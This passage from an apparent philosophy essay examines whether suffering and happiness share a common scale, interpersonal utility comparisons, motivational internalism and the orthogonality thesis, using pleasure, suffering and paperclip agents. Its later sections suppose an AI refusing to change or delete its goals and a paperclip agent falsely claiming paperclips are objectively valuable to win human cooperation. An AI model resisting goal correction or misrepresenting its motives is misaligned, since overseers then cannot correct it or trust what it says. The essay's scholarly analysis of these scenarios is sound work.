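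The proposal also wouldn't determine w by itself. Tännsjö holds that a unit of pleasure counts as much as a unit of displeasure, so for him w is 1. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld agrees that happiness and suffering are measurable on one scale, but he thinks suffering is more bad than happiness is good, so his w is greater than 1. They could agree on how many units of each an outcome contains and still disagree about which outcome is better.

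Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, says there is no obvious natural unit of happiness or suffering. Benthamite answered him in a short video by suggesting a physical one. The happiest brain that could be built from a certain number of elementary particles would have one unit of happiness, and the brain that suffers most, built from the same number, would have one unit of suffering. This defines two units but doesn't show that they are the same size. We could also call the height of Everest one unit of height and the depth of the Mariana Trench one unit of depth, but the trench would still be deeper than the mountain is high. We know this because we can measure both in metres, and we are still looking for an equivalent unit for happiness and suffering.

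### Reading the answer off a brain

Measuring brain activity would not by itself show how much suffering equals a given amount of happiness. Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would measure pleasure directly. Suppose a modern version reads +70 while Ann enjoys a concert and −70 while Ben has a toothache. Even if it measures their brain activity perfectly, whoever programmed it had to decide which activity in Ben's brain counts as suffering equal in amount to Ann's happiness. Knutsson takes this point from the philosopher Lars Bergström, who calls such proposals "science fiction methods" and says they presuppose the answer.

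Comparing suffering with pleasure also requires choosing a zero point between them. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2015) gives the example of a simple learning program whose rewards range from 0 to 1. If we treat 0.5 as neutral, a reward of 0.7 looks like a small pleasure, but if we treat 1 as neutral, nearly every reward looks like suffering. The zero point seems less arbitrary in humans, since we can often tell whether we are enjoying something, but that doesn't help us compare the size of a pleasure with the size of a pain.

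Psychologists measure things they can't observe, such as anxiety and intelligence, by proposing a measure and checking whether it varies with behaviour and circumstances as they expect. Knutsson finds this approach unattractive for happiness and suffering, because the correct measure might not behave as we expect. Successful predictions also couldn't show that an instrument gives the true ratio of suffering to happiness. If a second instrument tripled every suffering reading and left the happiness readings unchanged, scientists could adjust their equations and predict exactly the same behaviour with it.

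### Is "greater" a psychological claim?

Setting a common scale for pain and pleasure may itself involve a value judgement. Knutsson quotes Hurka (2010), who imagines a critic objecting that when we call a pain more intense than a pleasure, we mean only that the pain is more evil than the pleasure is good, and that no separate psychological fact makes it so. In 1979, James Griffin had claimed more cautiously that in many situations, judging some happiness to be greater than some unhappiness isn't distinct from judging that one would prefer to have both.

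Parfit also thought that "greater" is normative here. Suppose we can see a sublime view from a mountain only by enduring intense cold. He would say that the pleasure is greater than the pain if the nature of the two experiences gives us reason to choose both rather than neither. He thought such claims, though normative, could often be true. If he is right, there could be a fact about w that no instrument could detect, because it would be a fact about reasons. We would then need an argument that those reasons hold for every agent, which Parfit's account of "greater" doesn't provide.

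Hurka's critic seems to go too far. The suffering agent could admit that the ecstasy in Carnival is much stronger than the pain of a stubbed toe and still think the ecstasy worthless. She would contradict herself if "stronger" just meant "more good than the pain is bad". But she may be judging strength by signs such as how completely each feeling fills a person's attention. These signs help much less when we ask whether an hour of ecstasy is stronger than an hour of agony, or five times stronger. The critic's doubt is more convincing for these comparisons, which are the ones that would fix w.

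This dispute affects how we can describe the main views. Suppose Ruth says that outcome A contains 10 units of suffering, each counting three times as much as a unit of pleasure. Paul says that it contains 30 units of suffering, each counting the same as a unit of pleasure. Both subtract 30 for suffering and give A a value of 70. If the amount of suffering is a psychological fact, they disagree about both the amount and its weight. If there is no such fact, they may hold the same view and be using different words.

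In *What is the difference between weak negative and non-negative ethical views?*, Knutsson (2016) gives a more concrete example. One person thinks a researcher who makes the discovery she has worked for all her life is as happy as someone in suicidal despair is miserable. Another thinks only a far greater happiness, perhaps one no human has ever felt, would match that despair. Both could claim to give equal weight to equal amounts, so both views could be called "symmetric". Griffin seems to have treated this as a difficulty for people who give suffering more weight, but Knutsson points out that it is just as much a difficulty for people who give it equal weight, since they too need a way to tell when the amounts are equal.

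Scientific hypotheses can include such judgements. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova (2018) calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it is empirical but defines one of its terms by means of a value judgement. "Long commutes lower well-being" is mixed because researchers must decide whether well-being is pleasant feeling, satisfaction with life or good functioning before they can test it. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel wanted scientists to estimate how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. Anyone can similarly estimate that A is worth 50 more than B if w is 3. That estimate is as factual as the result of the sunflower competition, but it doesn't establish whether w is 3.

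Alexandrova thinks that mixed claims belong in science, but that researchers should make the value judgements behind them explicit and check whether people who otherwise disagree accept them. "A is better than B" does fairly well on this check, since people who put w at 1, 3 and 7 all accept it. Someone who puts w at 10 rejects it, and none of the measurement methods so far would show that she is wrong.

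### Tomasik's numbers and the sufferer's scale

Tomasik doesn't think there is a true exchange rate between suffering and pleasure. According to Knutsson, Tomasik studies evidence such as the reports of people who have suffered severely, then makes up numbers to express how bad he thinks one experience is compared with how good another is. If he says that a burned human suffers a certain number of times as much as a burned ant, he means that he cares, or should care, that many times as much about the human.

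The alternative is to imagine each outcome as a whole and ask which we prefer. Knutsson thinks Tomasik's method may be more transparent. The sum it produces may also surprise the user by conflicting with their overall impression, and they then have to revise one or the other.

Tomasik's weights are epistemically objective in Searle's sense, since anyone could find out by asking him how bad he thinks a burn is compared with the pleasure of a good meal. But his weights are facts about him, and the pleasure agent's weight of zero is equally a fact about that agent. Tomasik accepts this because he doesn't believe in moral truths. He invites other people to help promote the outcomes he favours, but doesn't claim that they would be mistaken to refuse.

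Ord objects that someone who gives suffering extra weight is substituting his own tastes for those of the people concerned, like someone who says mushrooms are bad for everybody because he dislikes them. Ord argues that we should instead use each person's own scale, which depends on how much she enjoys or suffers from an experience.

Tomasik replies that one person may have more than one scale. A woman might calmly agree to an hour of torture in exchange for years of happiness. During the torture, she would give up all those years to make it stop. Afterwards, she may forget how bad it was and say the bargain was worthwhile. Her exchange rate between suffering and happiness is finite when she is calm and unlimited when she is in agony. Tomasik thinks "there is no impartial point" from which to judge between the two rates, and he sides with the person being tortured.

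He also discusses the reverse case, in which someone has refused a brief, intense pleasure because of the suffering it would cause later. After a taste of the pleasure, he might accept any amount of future suffering to keep it going. His exchange rate at that moment would be zero. If we side with the woman because of what she would give up while in agony, we need a reason not to side with him as well.

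Ord could answer that neither of them is a good judge. He cares about how much they suffer or enjoy themselves, not what they would agree to, and agony makes it hard to think about anything else. Tomasik accepts that choices made under strong emotion or during an addiction are unreliable evidence. But if we ignore what people choose and say, we again face the problem of calibrating the instrument. Ord's advice rules out obvious mistakes, such as assuming everyone hates mushrooms, but it doesn't give us a value for w.

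### Priority, symmetry and rough comparison

Many people who give suffering priority don't rely on a claim about intensity. Tomasik thinks that the processes behind happiness and suffering are fairly symmetric in principle, and that some possible mind could have a pleasure as strong as the worst pain. He imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss equally strong. It seems obvious to him that nobody should press it. He would object even if one person went through both the torture and the bliss, since she would want to stop existing during the torture, so his objection isn't only that the button is unfair to the tortured mind.

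The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* argues that suffering is a problem for the one who suffers, whereas the absence of happiness needn't be a problem for anyone, as in an empty room, where nobody is missing out. It also argues that if pleasure can outweigh equally intense suffering, it would in theory be right to torture some people for the pleasure of enough others.

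Defenders of symmetry can say that our intuitions about these cases are skewed. For our ancestors, a fatal injury ended every future chance to reproduce, while mating successfully once gained comparatively little, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. We may then find it hard to imagine a pleasure that matches torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that evolution also gave us a strong bias towards staying alive, which may make us too ready to believe that pleasure makes up for pain. It cites people who have felt unusually intense bliss and still give suffering priority. Neither side can tell how far to correct for these biases without some idea of what an unbiased judgement would be.

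Ord's main argument for weighing suffering and happiness equally is that people willingly accept some suffering for the sake of happiness. They sprint for a bus to get to the theatre, or stay hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, where the units measure how much each affects a person's own well-being. Everyone would be better off by 5 units. But if suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, the trade makes the world worse, so anyone who gives suffering that much weight has to oppose something that benefits everybody.

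Knutsson notes that suffering could get extra weight at either of two stages. Suffering might do more to make a life bad than happiness does to make it good, or a bad life might do more to make the world bad than a good life does to make it good. Ord's argument applies only to extra weight at the second stage. Someone who puts it at the first can accept every bargain that leaves people better off, but then needs a measure of happiness and suffering that doesn't rely on their contribution to well-being. Someone might also allow people to accept suffering for their own later happiness but refuse to impose it on one person for the sake of another. Ord's examples don't count against that view, and in Carnival different creatures may have the ecstasy and the agony.

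A more extreme view is that no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering. Ord argues against this by imagining 100 levels of pain between a pinprick and extreme agony, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is twice as bad as the one below, agony is about 10³⁰ times as bad as a pinprick, but not infinitely worse. If some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, then a large enough amount should outweigh agony. To reject this conclusion, it seems we have to say that at some point a barely noticeable increase makes pain infinitely worse.

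Knutsson replies, in a passage that *against negative utilitarianism* quotes, that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. Each addition could be worth less than the one before, so that all the happiness in the world never added up to more than, say, a million units of value. Suffering worse than that would outweigh any amount of happiness, with no sudden jump between one pain and the next. But in a world close to the ceiling, even a vast increase in happiness would make almost no difference. Ord had considered something like this and found it unintuitive, but it is easier to believe than a sudden jump.

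Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism, the family of views that give suffering more weight than pleasure or count only suffering. Knutsson disagrees and points to Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who described themselves as members of that family.

Pleasure and suffering may also be only roughly comparable. Parfit thought that the relative value of such experiences would be "very imprecise". Suppose the correct view is that w lies between 3 and 6 and has no more precise value. A is then better than B, because every value in that range is below 8. Garden is better than Carnival, because every value is above 2.25. If the range were 1 to 10, neither comparison would have an answer. A privileged ranking can therefore settle both comparisons without a precise exchange rate. But something must still fix the ends of the range,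 and the same difficulty arises in saying what that could be.

### Comparing the strength of desires

We might avoid these problems by measuring how strongly people want things, since we can at least observe their choices. Suppose two friends, Lena and Omar, have to choose between the beach and a museum. For each friend, we give each outcome a number, called a utility, based on how much that friend wants it.

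| | Beach | Museum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lena | 1 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total after doubling Omar's scale | 1 | 1.2 |

If we double Omar's numbers, the museum wins instead of the beach. Economists infer utilities from people's choices, including choices between gambles, and Omar would make the same choices whether we wrote 0.6 or 1.2. We therefore can't use his choices to determine which number is right. The game theorist Binmore begins *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) with Jeremy Bentham's remark that adding one man's happiness to another's is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears.

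One way to compare the strength of different creatures' desires is to assume that similar creatures have similar desires. *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?* gives the example of wanting water after a day without any. If Lena and Omar want water equally then, and Omar wants to see the museum half as much as he wants the water, we can compare his desire to see the museum with Lena's other desires. This seems reasonable for two humans with similar bodies, and is probably how we compare people in everyday life. But it is an extra assumption that their choices don't establish, and it doesn't help with a paperclip agent that never gets thirsty.

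Another way is the zero-one rule, which gives every agent's best outcome a 1 and their worst outcome a 0. Lena and Omar would then tie. If we apply the rule to our three agents, and assume that each unit of what they want matters to them as much as the last, we get these figures:

| World | Pleasure agent | Suffering agent | Paperclip agent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnival | 1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 1.00001 |
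| Garden | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Factory | 0 | 0.875 | 1 | 1.875 |

Factory has by far the highest total. But the total measures how well each world satisfies the three agents, so it shows which world is best only if satisfying desires is what makes a world good. The figures also depend on which worlds we include. If we added a fourth world with 10,000 units of pleasure, the pleasure agent's score for Carnival would drop from 1 to about 0.01.

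*The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarises an argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman that the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare how far people's preferences are satisfied. He applies the rule to a person's whole preference ranking, so adding a world to the list of options wouldn't change the comparison. But he thinks the rule works only if an agent's utility has an upper and a lower limit. Our agents want as much pleasure or as many paperclips as possible, so they may have no best outcome to score as 1. If so, Hausman would say that we can't compare them at all.

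Rescaling also prevents us from settling w by averaging. In *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Tomasik shows that someone who is unsure between two moral views can get opposite results by averaging them, depending on what she holds fixed. Suppose she thinks w is equally likely to be 1 or 10. If she counts a unit of pleasure as 1, a unit of suffering counts for 5.5 on average, which is above 2.25, so Garden is better than Carnival. If she counts a unit of suffering as 1 instead, a unit of pleasure is worth either 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55. Carnival then scores 55 − 40 = 15 and Garden scores 5.5, so Carnival is better. Her doubts are the same in both calculations, and they give her no basis for choosing whether to hold pleasure or suffering fixed.

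## What would follow for agents who disagree

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, there is a privileged ranking, and it puts the relief of agony above paperclips. Even if the paperclip agent checked every step of a proof of this and found no mistake, it might still go on making paperclips.

### Knowing what is good and not caring

Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to do what is right, which most people have but someone could lack. (The dispute over internal and external reasons was about which reasons people have. This one is about whether a judgement must move the person who makes it.)

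The usual test case is the amoralist. He agrees that he ought to return a wallet he has found but feels no inclination to do so. Externalists such as Brink think we can easily imagine such a man and conclude that internalism is false. Internalists reply that we have misdescribed him. Hare suggested that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, so that "I ought to return it" means only that most people would say I ought to.

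Some amoralists may only be reporting what other people think when they call something wrong. But suppose an amoralist concludes on his own that eating eggs is wrong, in a society where everyone else thinks it is fine, and goes on eating omelettes without a qualm. He can't be reporting what other people think, because no one else thinks eating eggs is wrong.

Michael Smith defended a weaker internalism, on which someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for a depressed woman who knows she ought to answer a friend's letters but has no desire to. The amoralist isn't depressed, so it is less clear what makes him irrational, unless being unmoved is itself irrational.

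If the stronger internalism is true, an agent motivated only to make paperclips can't sincerely judge that it ought to prevent agony. It could use the proof to predict what humans will call good, or it could acquire a second motive, in which case it would no longer care only about paperclips. If externalism is true, it could accept the proof and keep making paperclips. Smith's view would let us call the agent irrational, but that wouldn't change its behavior.

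### Häggström's three conditions

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligent machine wouldn't turn everyone into paperclips. They reasoned that it would, by definition, surpass humans in virtually every domain of thought, including ethics, so it would see how wrong its goal was and adopt a better one.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge any new goal by that one, just as it would judge a pill that made it benevolent. Switching to preserving ecosystems, for example, would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so the machine would refuse.

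He allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip agent and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the agent obeys, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The agent obeys and rewrites its own goal, but only because doing so results in more paperclips.

Häggström accepts that moral truth could defeat this reasoning, but only if three things hold:

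- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns it must act on it.

He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his argument is slightly circular, because he assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal like making paperclips, which couldn't happen if the Tall Order were true.

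The last condition requires more than internalism usually implies. A smoker can have some motivation to quit and still light another cigarette, and a paperclip agent with a faint reluctance to cause agony might cause it anyway.

The last two conditions are also hard to meet together. If we say that nobody has really learned that agony is bad until she is moved to prevent it, it is easier to explain why learning the truth would change an agent's behaviour, but intelligence may not be enough for learning it. If learning instead requires only following a proof, an intelligent agent could do it, but we would need some other explanation of why the agent must act on what it has learned.

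Even if all three conditions hold, humans might not benefit. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposed sparing the Milky Way from this conversion. The true morality might also leave some choices open. If it ruled out Factory but didn't rank Carnival against Garden, two reformed paperclip agents could both obey it and build different worlds.

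### What the orthogonality thesis claims

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, with more or less any final goal. This is a claim about which agents are possible. It doesn't cover how likely each combination is, which goals engineers will actually produce, or whether some goals are better than others, so it isn't a denial of moral realism, though it is often mistaken for one.

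*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) restates the thesis as logical independence, meaning that a highly intelligent system could have a catastrophic goal without contradiction. Such a system might still be impossible to build, so warnings about future machines need the stronger claim that somebody could build one. But its coherence alone would be enough to show that intelligence by itself doesn't guarantee good values.

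Suppose it is an attitude-independent fact that agony is bad. That fact doesn't rule out a brilliant planner who has never thought about agony, or who has thought about it and doesn't care, just as the fact that smoking causes cancer doesn't rule out a well-informed smoker. To show that such a planner is impossible, a realist would also need the other two conditions in the Tall Order. A realist who rejects either of them can accept the orthogonality thesis.

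Refuting the thesis wouldn't establish realism either. The thesis could be false because some goals are too complicated for any mind to hold, for example, and we would learn nothing from that about which goals are good.

### Would a more intelligent agent find better values?

Several papers from 2026 give a more hopeful account of what intelligence would bring. Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that if there are discoverable moral facts, a superintelligent AI is much more likely than humans to discover them. People are swayed by how a problem is framed, can't compare many ethical theories at once, and cling to the moral views they already have, but a machine could correct all of these faults.

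Even an unbiased reasoner needs some values to start from. If Street is right that we can test value judgements only against other value judgements, a faster and more careful mind may only arrive at a more consistent version of the values it began with.

Lu also thinks such an AI would be more likely than humans to act on the moral facts, because it would surpass them both at moral reasoning and at intending to do what is right. But reasoning well about what is right doesn't require intending to do it. A novelist can work out exactly what a saint would do without intending to do the same. On Lu's definitions, a system without moral intentions has no ethics of its own, so the theory wouldn't apply to a paperclip agent that reasoned flawlessly about ethics but had no such intentions.

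Lu worries that the AI's goals might be alien to us and its reasoning too abstract to follow. If it told us that the correct goal was to spread intelligence through the universe, we might not be able to tell whether it had discovered this or merely wanted it. An agent that wanted to make paperclips and needed our cooperation would have a strong incentive to claim it had discovered that paperclips are objectively valuable.

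Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths to theorems, which are the same whether a human, an extraterrestrial or an AI proves them. If morality is like that, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree on it. She concludes that, if there are objective moral truths, an AI agent will depart from human values only where humans have got those truths wrong. But she also says that free agents can recognise an obligation and choose not to fulfil it, so an AI could depart from human values even where humans are right.

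Her other suggestion doesn't depend on realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because they face similar conditions, and intelligent social beings of any kind might likewise arrive at similar norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. But a group can follow that rule and still slaughter outsiders, and Sekatskaya herself says this kind of convergence depends on cooperation remaining useful to everyone.

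She also asks why an AI that could rewrite itself would keep a concern for humans. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Most of us would refuse it, even for a large reward, and an AI that truly identified with its concern for humans might refuse to delete that concern. Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi uses the same reasoning, which applies equally to a paperclip agent that won't delete its concern for paperclips. It explains how values might last once an agent has them, but not why an intelligent agent would care about humans in the first place.

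In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) gives only "low" confidence to the idea that more sentient beings have a higher morality. He is more confident that highly sentient minds would vary more than humans do, with the best better than we can imagine and the worst more malicious. These ratings are subjective, but greater variety is closer to what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

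### Heylighen's case against separating intelligence from values

Heylighen (2026) makes the most direct attack in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that animals' knowledge and values evolved together because perception picks out what matters for survival, such as food and predators. Language models, which learn to continue human-written text, also acquire knowledge and values together. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will very probably continue with something like "morally wrong", because people write that sort of thing.

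This may well be true of the systems we have, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires these particular values. If Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters trained a model on their own literature, it would presumably complete "Building a heap of 91 is" with equally disapproving words, and it could be as good at chemistry as a model trained on ours.

Heylighen also argues that any intelligent agent needs some way to ignore almost everything, and that a broad set of values provides it. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, far too many to examine, and the real world offers even more possibilities. An agent obsessed with paperclips would have to consider every hurricane, termite and sunspot that might interfere with production, and it would never finish.

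He is surely right that no agent could calculate the very best way to make paperclips, but the paperclip agent only has to make them well. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every sequence of moves, because they concentrate on promising ones. They protect the king only because this helps them win. A paperclip agent could learn to watch steel prices, fire alarms and its employees' moods, and care about them only as means to making paperclips.

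Heylighen could answer that chess is a tiny, closed world whose methods don't carry over to the open world. That is a serious reason to doubt that anyone could build a paperclip agent. But human engineers cope with the open world by learning what is relevant to their projects, and his argument doesn't show that an agent must value a thing for its own sake to notice that it is relevant.

### If no ranking is privileged

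Suppose instead that no ranking is objectively correct. It wouldn't follow that all concerns are equally important, though people often infer this, because calling them equal is also a way of ranking them. Similarly, runners in a race that officials call off haven't tied just because none of them beat another.

A and B tie only if each ranks at least as high as the other (A ≽ B and B ≽ A), and without a privileged ranking, neither relation holds for every agent. So we can't infer that A and B tie just because neither is above the other. That inference looks valid because it holds in a complete ranking, which we don't have here.

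Saying that preventing agony and making a paperclip are equally important for every agent would also be a strong claim, because it would privilege a ranking in which the two tie. The suffering agent would be wrong to care more about preventing agony, and the paperclip agent would be wrong to care more about making paperclips. If attitudes make value claims true, preventing agony matters more from the suffering agent's standpoint and less from the paperclip agent's, and the two tie only for someone who cares about them equally.

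Tolerance doesn't follow from the absence of a privileged ranking either. "Nobody should impose their values on others" is a claim about what to do. If it is correct for every agent, whatever they care about, then at least one value is privileged after all. If it is correct only for agents who value tolerance, the paperclip agent can ignore it, and the suffering agent may feel free to sabotage the furnaces unless she values tolerance.

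People who reject objective values can still have a motive to help others, though some conclude that nothing is worth caring about. Joe Carlsmith has asked whether, without objective values, curing diseases is so different from collecting stamps, since each is just something that somebody cares about. But a doctor treats a sick child because the child is in pain, and the pain is still there whatever she decides about metaethics. If she had wanted to help only because helping was objectively good, she would have lost her motive, but that would be because of what she happened to want.

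### What should a benevolent person give the paperclip agent?

Suppose Nora wants to help others and has a tonne of spare steel. She could turn it into paperclips on a distant planet, and the paperclip agent would never hear about them. The agent would prefer her to do this, but it is unclear whether this would help the agent.

In discussing benevolence, Carlsmith distinguishes what someone prefers from what is good for them. He would rather have a well-wisher make a future utopia 5% more likely than send him on a luxury cruise, even though he would never see the utopia. The cruise may do more for his welfare, but he would be annoyed to receive it.

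In another of his examples, a hedonist can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. Both of them want Sally to have the nine. If the hedonist gives them five each for their own good, both will wish the hedonist hadn't.

A realist who gave people pleasure when they wanted something else could at least say that pleasure really is good for them. If no ranking is privileged, the hedonist can't appeal to any such fact. Carlsmith compares her to Johnny Appleseed, an American famous for planting apple trees, giving them to farmers who want cherries. This is the main argument for giving the paperclip agent paperclips. We would like others to help us on our own terms, and some of our passions would look silly to an alien. Carlsmith sympathizes even with a man who longs for a faraway box to contain an even number of tennis balls.

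If the agent has feelings and finds out about the new paperclips, it will be pleased, and most theories of welfare would count that as helping it. If it never finds out, Nora has helped it only if getting what you want is good for you even when you don't know you have it. If the agent feels nothing, it may have no welfare to improve. Carlsmith's sympathy fades in this case, which makes him uneasy, because the unfeeling agent seems to have the same preferences as the one with feelings. The agent wouldn't care whether anyone had helped it, because it doesn't want the paperclips for its own benefit.

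Nora might try to avoid imposing her values by giving everyone's preferences equal weight. This sounds neutral, but to apply the policy she has to answer questions on which people's values differ:

- **What has preferences?** If having preferences just means behaving in a way that we can usefully predict by talking about goals, then companies, thermostats and perhaps forest fires have them.
- **Do merely possible agents count?** A paperclip agent that doesn't exist yet might prefer that Nora use her steel for paperclips instead of for building it. There are also infinitely many possible agents, with every ranking and its reverse.
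- **How strong is each preference?** Nora needs a common scale, and rescaling one agent's utilities can change which outcome wins.

The policy can also require terrible things. Suppose sadists want someone to suffer in a patch of desert that none of them will ever visit. If there are enough of them, their preferences outweigh the victim's. With enough distant paperclip agents, the policy could likewise require Nora to build factories instead of saving lives. If a machine kept producing new agents with random goals, her duties would change with every batch.

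She could refuse to count the sadists' preferences, but she would then be relying on her own values, which the policy was supposed to avoid. Counting all preferences equally is therefore another value that an agent may or may not have. Our three agents don't have it, since they would reject the policy whenever it led to less pleasure, more suffering or fewer paperclips, respectively.

Carlsmith concludes that benevolent people have to accept promoting their own values to some extent, while still going a long way to help others get what they value. Nora can therefore make the paperclip agent a few paperclips out of kindness but refuse to give up a hospital for paperclips. She can refuse without claiming that the agent is mistaken, though this may not make her refusal any more persuasive to the agent.

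### What is left to disagree about

Müller and Cannon suggested that someone who isn't a moral realist can only report what counts as a risk "in my ethics", and can't discuss whether anyone else's ethics is better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism, yet says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day.

Such discussions can correct errors of fact. The pleasure agent might prefer some world because he believes its millions of fish are ecstatic, and a biologist might show him that they feel nothing. Discussion can also expose incoherence. Someone who prefers Carnival to Garden, Garden to Factory and Factory to Carnival has a reason to think again, since whichever world she picks, she likes another better. Most people also have many values they have never fully worked out, so an argument can change their minds even when no fact is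 in dispute.

Our three agents are fully informed and coherent, and each has only one final aim, so none of this applies to them. Their remaining conflict is over which world to create. Lu objects that relativism can only describe such a conflict between humans and a superintelligent AI, and gives no guidance on what to do about it. Lu is right, but a theory of what makes value claims true doesn't have to provide that guidance. People can still use their values to decide whether to fight, give way or make a deal.

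Suppose the suffering agent and the paperclip agent would end up with Carnival if they fought. Both prefer Factory, which has 5 units of suffering instead of 40 and a million paperclips instead of 20. So they both gain by agreeing on Factory, even though they agree about nothing else.

The paperclip and suffering agents may be able to do better still. If they replaced Factory's attendants with machines that feel nothing, suffering would fall to zero, which is as good for the suffering agent as Garden. Suppose this reduced output by 1,000 of the million paperclips. The paperclip agent might accept that loss to stop the suffering agent from sabotaging production. The pleasure agent, who had no part in the deal, would get a world with no pleasure.

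Sekatskaya proposes a social contract between humans and AI on similar grounds, because each side could have its own reasons to cooperate even if they never came to share any values. But the terms of a bargain depend on what each side could get without it. If the paperclip agent could build Factory by itself and had nothing to fear from sabotage, it would have no reason to give up any paperclips to spare the attendants.
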